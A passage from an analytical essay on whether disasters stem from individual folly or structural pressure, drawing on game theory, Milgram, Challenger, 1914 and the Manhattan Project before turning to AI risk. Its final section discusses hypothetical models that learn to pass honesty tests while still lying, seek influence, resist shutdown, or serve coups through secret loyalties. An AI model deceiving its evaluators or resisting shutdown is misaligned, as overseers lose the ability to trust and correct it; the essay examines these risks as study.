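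These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent, but developers who read the same papers and run the same tests tend to make the same mistakes. If they always erred together, the risk would be 10% however many there were, and a vote would not reduce it. The figure for any real group is probably somewhere between the extremes.

The same arithmetic works in reverse when every party has a veto. If a good agreement needs all five developers to sign and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

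Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own advice to defer to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Much scientific and moral progress also began with people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures, and that in the past the curse may have usefully offset too much deference to authority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposite side. Both could be right about different cases, since a leaked document can start a debate that others then join, but releasing the rabbits could not be undone.

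### How careful people and firms disappear

Careless conduct can spread without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a region has 100 coach companies, of which 80 check their brakes weekly and 20 monthly. Weekly checks are expensive, so each year a quarter of the careful companies close and newcomers who check monthly take over their routes. The number of careful companies falls to 60 after one year and 19 after five, even though none of the managers who believed in weekly checks has stopped believing in them.

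Selection also works inside an organisation. If half the junior staff are cautious, and each round of promotion favours the less cautious by two to one, after three rounds only one senior manager in nine is cautious.

This makes the replacement test harder to use. An investigator who arrived in the fifth year would find careless managers almost everywhere, and would probably conclude that a better manager could have prevented any particular crash. That would be true, but only for a few months, because the better manager's company would then close too. A structure can thus produce what look like individual failures by driving out the more careful people.

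Selection favours careless companies only while carelessness is profitable. If a fatal crash reliably bankrupted the company responsible, companies that run checks monthly might close faster than those that run them weekly, and the more careful companies would take over their routes.

### Harm made of many small parts

A hundred workshops stand around a lake. A filter costs a workshop 50 a month. Each workshop without a filter fouls the water, which costs every workshop on the lake, including itself, 1 a month. An owner who goes without a filter saves 50 and loses 1, while the other 99 owners lose 1 each. If all the owners go without filters, each saves 50 and loses 100.

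This has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma with a hundred players, but having so many players makes it harder to escape. Two developers can watch each other and respond. On the lake, one owner's filter reduces each neighbour's monthly loss only from 100 to 99, so nobody would notice whether an owner had installed one or had broken a promise to do so. The owners may not even think they are doing harm, since each one's share is so slight.

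### Moloch and inadequate equilibria

The best-known popular account of such traps is Scott Alexander's long blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Its title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, which blames the ancient demon Moloch for the miseries of modern life. Alexander reads the poem as answering the question of who keeps the system going if everyone hates it. He thinks nobody does, and that picturing the system as a demon brings out "the degree to which the system isn't an agent" (reprinted in *Notes From Moloch*). *Moloch Hasn't Won*, by the blogger Zvi, counts fourteen traps in the essay. In one, fishermen would all gain from using filters but cannot punish those who refuse.

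In *Meditations On Moloch*, Alexander called the general pattern a *multipolar trap*. Competitors are all pursuing one thing, and one of them discovers that it can get ahead by sacrificing something else they all value. The rest must make the same sacrifice or be replaced by less scrupulous competitors, so the trap combines a race to the bottom with selection. Alexander doubted that a society which used authority to escape these traps could compete with foreign rivals that did not. He put his hope in a "Gardener", a powerful entity that would optimise for human values.

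*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume wholly selfish people, and that the conclusion changes if they are even slightly less selfish. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom's evidence is a stronger objection. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that had shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for generations, in some cases centuries, without ruining them. These resources were neither privately owned nor controlled by a distant state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, no one could send more cows to the common alpine pasture than he could feed through the winter. Ostrom also studied groups that failed. The groups that lasted tended to have clear membership, rules that the users had helped to make, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started mild and rose for repeated offences.

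Ostrom's evidence shows that people can escape such traps. It doesn't refute the arithmetic behind them, because her villagers escaped largely by changing the payoffs, so that an extra cow brought a fine. They also needed to be able to count one another's cows and to expect to share the pasture for the rest of their lives. In a race that ends when somebody wins, the parties expect fewer future dealings with one another, so they have less reason to cooperate.

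Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk, approached the subject as an outsider who suspects that experts are getting something wrong. In his short 2017 book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, he asks when a person should expect to be able to do something unusually well. He sorts the causes of society-wide failure into three groups. In the first, decision-makers would gain little or even lose by helping those affected. In the second, decision-makers cannot reliably get information that others have, as the coach passengers cannot learn about the brakes. In the third, everyone is stuck in a Nash equilibrium that is worse than another available one, as when everyone chooses speed in the stag hunt.

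The main weakness of this approach is that it is too easy to apply. Almost any bad result looks like a stuck system to someone who does not know the reasons behind it. An outsider may have found a real trap, may have missed a constraint that insiders understand, or may be looking at one incompetent official. Yudkowsky's categories are therefore more useful as hypotheses to check than as a diagnosis. To show that a group is stuck in a bad equilibrium, one has to identify a better equilibrium and explain why no member would gain by leaving it once everybody was there.

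### What people do in a race game

All these calculations assume particular payoffs and people who respond to them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid real people to play a race game. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs as companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in that round. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

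The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, which makes nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

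The rules imply the following average earnings for each player in a nine-round race. The last column is what people actually did.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two reckless players did slightly better than two careful ones, so there was no trap. At 60% and 90%, two careful players did far better than two reckless ones, yet players still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Unsafe was tempting because a single Unsafe round was enough to win the whole prize against a rival who always played Safe. Even at 90%, that one round would have brought a player about 99 units on average instead of 59.

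Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played. The researchers added the 10% group after the first results did not match their model.

They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was copying. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. One would expect this in a stag hunt, where a player who sees the other go fast has less reason to take care. The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. In the fullest analysis, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both had just played Safe, but this result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant without players'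 first moves (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so without a comparison group who faced the same risks and rewards alone, it cannot show that competition made people less careful. It is better evidence that recklessness spreads from one player to another than that racing causes it. The stakes were also just a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the danger in an AI race is mainly to other people.

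Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which players gradually adopt whichever strategy earns more, a form of selection. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when selection is fairly strong, the simulation predicts 99% Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. Real people were far from these extremes. The simulation came close to their behaviour only when selection was very weak and players often switched strategy at random.

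Pham and colleagues had seven AI models play the same two-player game. Although the rules and prizes were the same for every player, the models' average rate of Unsafe play in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Some of this may reflect confusion about the game. A different, smaller model that the researchers tested recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

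## What do experiments and past disasters show about people and their situations?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested how strongly situations affect what people do, and whether onlookers notice this influence. If onlookers overlook it, inquiries into disasters will find too many fools and villains. Replacing the people in charge will prevent less harm than one might hope if the influence is strong.

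### Do observers blame people too readily?

In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), Jones and Harris gave 51 Duke University students a short essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer, and asked them to estimate the writer's true opinion. In some booklets the exam question let the writer choose a side, and in others it told him which side to argue. The average estimates, on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him), were as follows.

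| Essay | Writer chose the side | Instructor assigned the side |
|---|---|---|
| For Castro | 59.6 | 44.1 |
| Against Castro | 17.4 | 22.9 |

The students only partly allowed for the assignment. Their estimates for assigned essays on opposite sides were 21 points apart, half the 42-point gap for freely chosen ones. If they had thought an assigned essay revealed nothing about its writer, there would have been no gap. When Jones and Harris repeated the experiment with debate speeches, the assignment again halved the gap, from 35 points to 18. Students who read an assigned pro-Castro speech knew that the debater had little choice, and rated his freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 was complete freedom. Some students had just written an assigned speech themselves, but this made no clear difference to their estimates.

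Psychologists call this tendency correspondence bias or, less neutrally, the fundamental attribution error. Researchers have replicated it with the same method for over 30 years, according to Carleton College's teaching page *Possible Explanations*. Jones and Harris concluded, more cautiously than the second name suggests, that people do consider constraints but "perhaps" give them less weight than would be rational. They thought this could be reasonable, since someone who can produce decent arguments for Castro may be more likely than most to have some sympathy for him. In a third experiment, on racial segregation, they tried to remove that reason by giving the speaker a list of ready-made arguments. The side he took still strongly affected what listeners thought he believed.

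Jones and Harris knew that the situation explained the assigned essays because they had designed the experiment that way. Investigators of a real disaster don't start with that knowledge, and they can overstate the situation's role as well as understate it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe attributed the Uber crash partly to career pressure, since the engineers wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. The NTSB's findings point more to ordinary neglect by managers.

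Textbooks often make a separate claim that people explain their own behaviour by their situation and other people's by their character. In 2006 the psychologist Bertram Malle tested this by combining 173 published studies and found almost no difference. The average effect was between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the measure, whereas researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. For decades, textbooks had cited a handful of favourable studies and overlooked many that found no effect or the opposite one.

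Malle's result is compatible with that of Jones and Harris, who studied only how people judge others. Someone who overlooked the situation equally when judging herself and other people would show the bias that Jones and Harris found, but not the difference that Malle was looking for. Malle did find that difference for bad events, with people blaming circumstances more for their own failures than for other people's. It was reversed for good events, where people took more personal credit for their own successes than they gave others. After a disaster, then, we should expect a manager to say that her rivals left her no choice and her critics to say that she was greedy, whichever of them is right.

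### Milgram's obedience experiments

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of memory and learning. Each volunteer, or "teacher", was told to shock a "learner" using a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts, and to press the next switch after each mistake (Milgram, 1963). The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used a series of set prompts, ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on" (FORRT, *Obedience to Authority*).

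In the best-known version, the learner shouted in protest from the next room and later fell silent, and 25 of 40 people went on to 450 volts. That was about 500 times the rate psychiatrists had predicted. But Milgram ran 23 versions, and the results varied widely. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to the maximum, and 43.6% of the 740 people did so. These are some of the differences between versions.

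| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switches, and the participant only reads out the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Learner protests from the next room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter leaves, giving a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Learner is the participant's friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
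| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

When participants chose the voltage themselves, hardly any gave the maximum, so a wish to hurt people does not explain the results. Haslam and Perry write in The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments* that the most powerful factor was whether the experimenter directed the participant to keep raising the shocks. Because Milgram designed versions as he went along, with only 20 or 40 people in each, small differences between versions mean little, but the difference between 37 and 1 out of 40 is far too large to be chance.

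These figures also illustrate the replacement test. When the experimenter gave the orders, another ordinary person acting as the teacher would probably have gone to 450 volts too, so the harm, had the shocks been real, would count as structural. When the teacher chose the voltage, almost any replacement would have stopped earlier, so going to 450 volts would be an individual failure.

#### Does the effect hold up?

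Researchers who repeat Milgram's obedience experiment today usually stop at the tenth switch, 150 volts, for ethical reasons. In a Polish version, *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), 36 of 40 people reached that point, compared with 31 of another 40 who had first taught the learner the material themselves. The researchers had hoped that teaching would create a bond and reduce obedience, but the difference was not statistically significant. A second Polish team compared male and female professors as authority figures. Petrova (2026), in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, reports that 90% of participants complied fully with the man and 88% with the woman.

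These high figures are less comparable with Milgram's than they look. *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* analysed eight versions of his experiment and found that people were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be let out. The 2025 experiment omitted that request to spare its participants stress, so it shows that people will press ten switches when told to, but not how many would have continued after the learner asked to be let out.

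Researchers also disagree about whether Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes 91 conversations recorded right after the sessions, in which most obedient participants said they had continued because they thought the learner was not really being harmed. Gina Perry, who led the reanalysis of Milgram's unpublished data, concluded that their obedience was less automatic than he claimed. Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris defend Milgram in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They point out that participants overwhelmingly told Milgram they had believed in the shocks, and that those who obeyed and those who refused reported very similar levels of belief. They also count 20 replications around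 the world, some of which only loosely resemble the original. In both data sets, people who had just gone to 450 volts had a motive to say they had known the shocks were harmless, so the similar levels of belief among those who obeyed and those who refused are the stronger evidence.

#### What made it hard to stop?

Milgram thought that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and feel less responsible. Other psychologists have proposed that participants identified with science and obeyed because they believed in the project. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy tested that idea against 136 of the original recordings. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that they checked whether each participant had followed all five steps of the supposed memory test for every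 shock, and that none of the fully obedient participants had. Obedient participants broke the procedure in 48% of the shock sequences, often by reading the next question over the learner's screams, which made a correct answer impossible. Those who eventually refused broke it in 31% of the sequences before they stopped.

The experimenter rarely corrected these lapses. Kaposi and Sumeghy suggest that his silence worked as a kind of coercion, because the stated purpose had collapsed but participants were still expected to give more shocks. The tapes don't show anyone's motives, and stress alone might explain the skipped steps. Still, the skipped steps are hard to reconcile with the idea that the participants were enthusiasts for memory research.

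Participants probably also obeyed because it was hard to confront the experimenter. The 2025 Polish paper cites a comparison of Milgram's versions by Künstler (2024). On average, 55% of participants went to the end in versions where stopping meant defying the experimenter face to face, and 11% did in the others. The same paper discusses a finding that critics of the agentic state have used against Milgram, which is that the politely worded prompts usually succeeded but participants who were told they had no choice always refused. The Polish researchers think the no-choice prompt failed partly because it contradicted an earlier promise that anyone could withdraw.

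### Bad apples and bad barrels

A laboratory session lasts about an hour and has one authority and no colleagues to consult later. The broadest evidence on conduct at work is *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, a 2010 meta-analysis by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño. It combined 136 studies from over 30 years of research on unethical choices in organisations. The "apples" are the people, the "barrels" are the organisations, and the "cases" are the moral issues, which differ in things like how serious the harm would be and whether the people around agree that it is wrong.

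All three mattered. People who readily manipulate others chose unethically more often, as did people who think that right and wrong depend entirely on circumstances. Unethical choices were also more common in organisations whose staff described a climate of everyone for himself, and less common where staff described concern for others or respect for rules. Once the researchers took other features of the organisation into account, enforcing a code of conduct had a detectable effect, but merely having one did not.

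Most of the correlations were modest, roughly between 0.1 and 0.4 in size. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9% of the variation (0.3 squared), so no single trait or feature of a workplace comes close to determining what people do. Several factors correlated more strongly with what people did than with what they said they intended to do, which suggests that some unethical choices are impulsive rather than calculated.

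A correlation between certain workplaces and bad behaviour does not prove that the workplaces cause it. Unscrupulous people may seek out firms that tolerate them, and careful people may leave, through the same selection process that drove the careful coach companies off their routes. Milgram's experiments are stronger evidence of cause because he changed the situation himself, though the workplace studies tell us more about ordinary jobs.

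### Errors, systems and normal accidents

In a 2000 article in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, the psychologist James Reason distinguished two ways of responding to an error in medicine or industry. In the *person approach*, an organisation attributes the error to the forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness of whoever made it, and responds with warnings, retraining or discipline. In the *system approach*, it expects people to make mistakes and asks why its defences did not catch this one. Reason compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so an accident happens only when the holes line up.

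Reason objected to the person approach because the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors in different people, including the best ones. If a hospital dismisses a nurse for confusing two drugs in identical bottles but keeps the bottles, another nurse could make the same mistake. The system approach can also go too far. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two doctors who work on patient safety, argued in 2009 that some colleagues kept neglecting to wash their hands even after hospitals had given them training and convenient dispensers, and that hospitals should then penalise those doctors.

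The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic about defences. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he classified technologies by two properties. A technology is *interactively complex* if its parts can affect one another in ways its operators neither expect nor immediately understand. It is *tightly coupled* if one step follows another so quickly and rigidly that nobody has time to intervene. In a system with both properties, small failures will sometimes combine into a disaster however good the staff are. Perrow called such accidents normal because the system's design makes them inevitable, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add parts that can interact.

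The main objection to Perrow's theory comes from researchers who studied organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier, for example, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can halt flight operations. Perrow could answer that a good record may only mean the accident has not happened yet. This reply is hard to refute, but that is also a weakness, because it makes the theory hard to test.

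### The *Challenger* accident

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a poorly designed joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through the joint. Perrow did not count it as a normal accident, because engineers had been worrying about the faulty part for years.

The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center disputed their evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for time to confer among themselves, overruled the engineers and approved the launch. The air temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C).

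A presidential commission led by William Rogers called the decision to launch Challenger flawed. It found that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, against their own engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the top NASA officials who gave final approval had not heard about the engineers' objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

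Some of this was a failure of competence. On the evening before the launch, the two sides argued about the earlier flights with damaged seals. Some of those flights had been warm, so the pattern looked inconclusive. Nobody compared them with the flights with undamaged seals. When the commission made that comparison, it found that heat had damaged seals on all four flights launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 launched at 66°F or above.

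The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her study expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that they had largely followed the rules. Hot gas first eroded an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, which the design did not allow for. The engineers studied the damage, judged that a margin of safety remained, took their finding through the required reviews and classed the risk as acceptable. When later flights brought worse damage, they repeated the process, each time starting from a slightly higher level of accepted damage. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, the idea that Barkett and colleagues later applied to AI companies. In Vaughan's account, managers rejected the engineers' case on the evening before the launch because it did not meet the standard of evidence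 that NASA always demanded.

The two accounts overlap more than summaries suggest. Like Vaughan, the commission described how NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks, apparently because they "got away with it last time". They differ most over the evening before the launch. Vaughan argues that managers were applying familiar standards to weak evidence, whereas the commission found that some gave in to a customer and others failed to pass on a warning. The comparison of all 24 flights is a problem for Vaughan's reading, because an able engineer could have made it from existing records, but also for a simple story of villains, because Thiokol's own engineers, who wanted to stop the launch, hadn't made it either.

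The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 is the nearest thing to a replacement test. Seventeen years after the loss of *Challenger*, with largely different people in charge, insulating foam broke off during launch and fatally damaged *Columbia*'s wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had gradually come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The official investigation found strong similarities to *Challenger*. This makes it likely that NASA's organisation would sooner or later have led able people to accept some fatal fault. But better managers might not have launched *Challenger* on that particular morning. As with the five coach companies, whether different people would have prevented the harm depends on whether the harm is one crash or a series of them.

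### July 1914

Historians have argued over the outbreak of the First World War for more than a century, and their best-known positions roughly match individual and structural failure. In *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (published in German in 1961), Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had willingly risked a general war to expand. He later argued that they had planned for one since at least December 1912, when Kaiser Wilhelm II discussed war with his military chiefs. His evidence included the "blank cheque" of early July 1914, Germany's promise to support Austria-Hungary whatever it did to Serbia, and a memorandum from that September in which the chancellor's office listed territory and economic control that Germany should gain.

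Critics replied that a list of war aims written after the fighting began cannot show why it began. Christopher Clark argued in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) that responsibility was shared much more widely. He wrote that leaders in Vienna, Belgrade, St Petersburg, Paris, London and Berlin all took risks that looked reasonable or defensive to them, without seeing how their rivals would interpret them. Clark called the war a tragedy and not a crime. Some of his critics think this is too lenient on the leaders in Berlin and Vienna, because they chose to turn an assassination into a war with Serbia and dismissed proposals for mediation.

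On either reading, we have to explain why a general war did not come earlier. The same powers, with much the same alliances and timetables, had been through crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, Bosnia in 1908 and the Balkans in 1912 and 1913 without one. The structure may have made war more likely in every crisis, but it did not make war certain, so the choices people made in July 1914 must have had some effect.

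Those choices also had structural causes. German generals feared that Russia's rearmament would make it too strong to defeat by about 1917, and some preferred to fight sooner. A government can choose war deliberately, as Fischer believed Germany did, and still do so because a rival's growth makes waiting look dangerous. Another leader might still have chosen differently. In 1887 Chancellor Otto von Bismarck resisted his generals' proposals for a preventive war against Russia, although his position was easier because Russia and France were not yet allies.

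On 1 August 1914, after a misleading report that Britain might keep France out of the war, the Kaiser asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that the deployment of a million men could not be improvised. After the war Hermann von Staab, a German general who knew the railways, published a book to show that the army could have done it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the railway timetables as their example of structure, but if Staab was right, Moltke's belief about the timetables constrained Germany more than the timetables did.

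### The Manhattan Project

The American programme to build an atomic bomb began largely out of fear that Germany would get one first. The fear was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's leading physicists and controlled uranium mines. But by 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and research continued only on a small scale. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg which showed that Germany was nowhere near making a bomb.

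The Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The first test took place in New Mexico in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Germany was the rival that had justified the project, but it was no longer a competitor for the last nine months or so, and had barely been one for much of the time before that. As in the stag hunt, the Americans had reason to go fast only as long as they believed the Germans might be doing so. People can therefore face all the pressures of a race because they believe a rival is still competing when it has already dropped out.

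The project continued partly from momentum, but there were also new reasons for it. In 1945 the United States was still fighting a deadly war against Japan, and many of the scientists thought the bomb would shorten it. Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union. Few of the people working on the project stopped to ask whether they would have joined it for these reasons.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he resigned, and he left at the end of the year. In a 1985 essay he recalled that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity. Others wanted to save American lives in the Pacific, and a few feared for their careers. Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left the project on grounds of conscience.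 He later helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

His departure shows that a scientist could leave, at least if he was a foreign civilian with a post to return to in Liverpool. It made no noticeable difference to the bomb, as one would expect from the one-party test. Security officers had wrongly suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues. They heard that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. In Milgram's experiments, seeing two other people refuse cut full obedience from 62.5% to 10%. His departure could not have had any such effect at Los Alamos because his colleagues didn't know it was a refusal, and nobody can say whether an open resignation would have.

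### People who refuse

Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* points out that Milgram's own explanation, which refers only to the situation, cannot account for the participants who refused in that same situation. In the best-known version of the experiment, 15 of 40 refused. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, also refused to sign the approval to launch *Challenger*, and his superior in Utah signed it instead.

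How much a refusal achieves depends on whether the work can go on without the person who refuses. Suppose a dangerous project needs the consent of all five people in a group, and each has a 62.5% chance of going along, as in Milgram's best-known version. If they decide independently, the chance that all five consent is 0.625 to the fifth power, or just under 10%. If the organisation divides the work so that each feels like the participant who only read out the questions, with a 92.5% chance of going along, the chance that all five consent rises to 68%. In a real organisation people watch one another, so early consent would make later consent more likely, and an early refusal would make it less likely. A single refusal would not stop the project if the organisation could bypass any one of the five, as happened to McDonald.

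These percentages describe groups, and they don't show that any particular person who obeyed was unable to refuse. Even in the version of Milgram's experiment with the most obedience, three of the 40 people stopped. That doesn't show how hard it would have been for the other 37 to stop, and whether those 37 deserve blame is a moral question that can't be answered from percentages. But some people in Milgram's laboratory did refuse, even though most obeyed, and that counts against a defence people often give after a disaster, that anyone in their place would have done the same.

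## How might advanced AI bring disaster through folly, malice or structure?

In Milgram's laboratory and at Los Alamos, the work depended on people who could refuse to do it. In most scenarios of disaster from advanced AI, machines do much of the work, so fewer people could hinder it by refusing. A careless developer might release a system that nobody can control, or a small group might use an obedient one to seize power. Or many people might each hand over a little control, for sensible reasons, until they can't get it back. No AI disaster on this scale has happened, so we can apply the tests for individual and structural failure only to hypothetical scenarios, and the results depend partly on what their writers assumed.

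### A developer that misreads its warnings

In a hypothetical case, a company tests a new model before release and catches it lying about what it has done. The engineers retrain it until it passes the same test, but the retraining only teaches it to recognise the test. The company takes the pass as proof of honesty and releases the model, and within two years customers have it running factories and payment systems. The model resists being shut down once it controls enough to do so.

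The company misread the second test. Suppose the retraining was as likely to have taught the model to spot the test as to have stopped the lying. If an honest model passes 99% of the time and a test-spotting liar passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is a liar only from 50% to 49%. With a new test that an honest model still passes 99% of the time but the liar passes only 20% of the time, a pass would lower the chance to 17% and a fail would raise it to 99%. A competent developer would have run the new test. Even if the model passed, such a developer would almost certainly not have released it with a one-in-six chance of its being a liar, so this is an individual failure by the replacement test.

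In the second half of a widely read forum post, *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a general reason to expect such models. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well because doing so gets it more influence. If developers favour systems that seem honest and helpful, a system that is neither will do best by seeming to be both. Christiano thought it very plausible that training would produce influence-seeking systems by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would do so almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

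Christiano also describes a version in which attentive people get no clear warning. Small failures happen occasionally, such as an automated company taking its customers' money and disappearing, and people deal with each one. If they do this well, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to take expensive precautions. The first large failure then comes during a war or a serious cyberattack, when many automated systems go wrong together and nobody can recover.

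*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the military coup in Chile on 11 September 1973. Six months earlier, President Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the congressional vote to 44%, from 36% in 1970, but he could do little to stop the armed forces from turning on him. A misaligned AI system that organised a takeover remotely might give as little sign of it as human conspirators would. If the developer had no warning, a competent replacement would probably have released the system too. Folly therefore explains a disaster best when somebody ignored evidence of the danger. Even then, structure may have contributed, for example if a company skipped a second test because a rival was a month behind.

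### A small group that seizes power

Anyone who wants to take over a country needs soldiers to control the streets and officials to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse or warn somebody. *AI enabled coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Somebody might build a secret loyalty into systems that a government or an army later adopts. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

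The more people a plot involves, the more likely it is to be exposed. If each conspirator has a 5% chance of giving it away, a plot with three members stays secret 86% of the time, and one with 20 members 36% of the time.

*How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a forum post from May 2026, argues that the number is falling. A month earlier, Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. The post considers a scenario from the Forethought report in which plotters hack an army's autonomous weapons during a constitutional crisis, disabling some and seizing others. Coups have succeeded with very few troops when other forces did not intervene, so a brief disruption at the right moment might be enough.

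Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could repair their systems before others had similar tools. The post's author considers this responsible, but notes that it let a private company decide who could defend themselves. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that if a company's AI systems suddenly become much more capable, its executives may face an unprecedented temptation to secretly make those systems loyal to themselves.

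The harm depends on an executive's order to build in that loyalty or to use the systems for a coup. An honest executive would not give the order, so by the replacement test this too is an individual failure. But every later holder of the post would have the same opportunity, and plotters would have good reason to infiltrate or pressure any company that controlled access to such systems. Preventing any one person from making the decision alone would also protect against dishonest successors.

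A plotter who replaced unreliable officers with AI would still have to worry about whoever supplied it. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research into why rulers both need and fear their armed forces. It argues that AI makes a state more powerful but also makes its leader dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them.

Preventing the folly scenario can make the malice scenario easier to bring about. As *Misalignment or misuse?* points out, very powerful AI that reliably did what people wanted could let those who controlled it dominate everyone else. Malice could also lead to the folly scenario. A comment on the forum version of *AI enabled coups* observes that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. If the systems were misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves.

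### Getting what people can measure

The first half of Christiano's post involves no careless developer or plotter. It starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that people care about. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how much crime it has prevented. A company can tell more easily whether an advertisement sold a product than whether the product improved the buyer's life. Machine learning tries a huge number of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it helps most with goals that are easy to measure.

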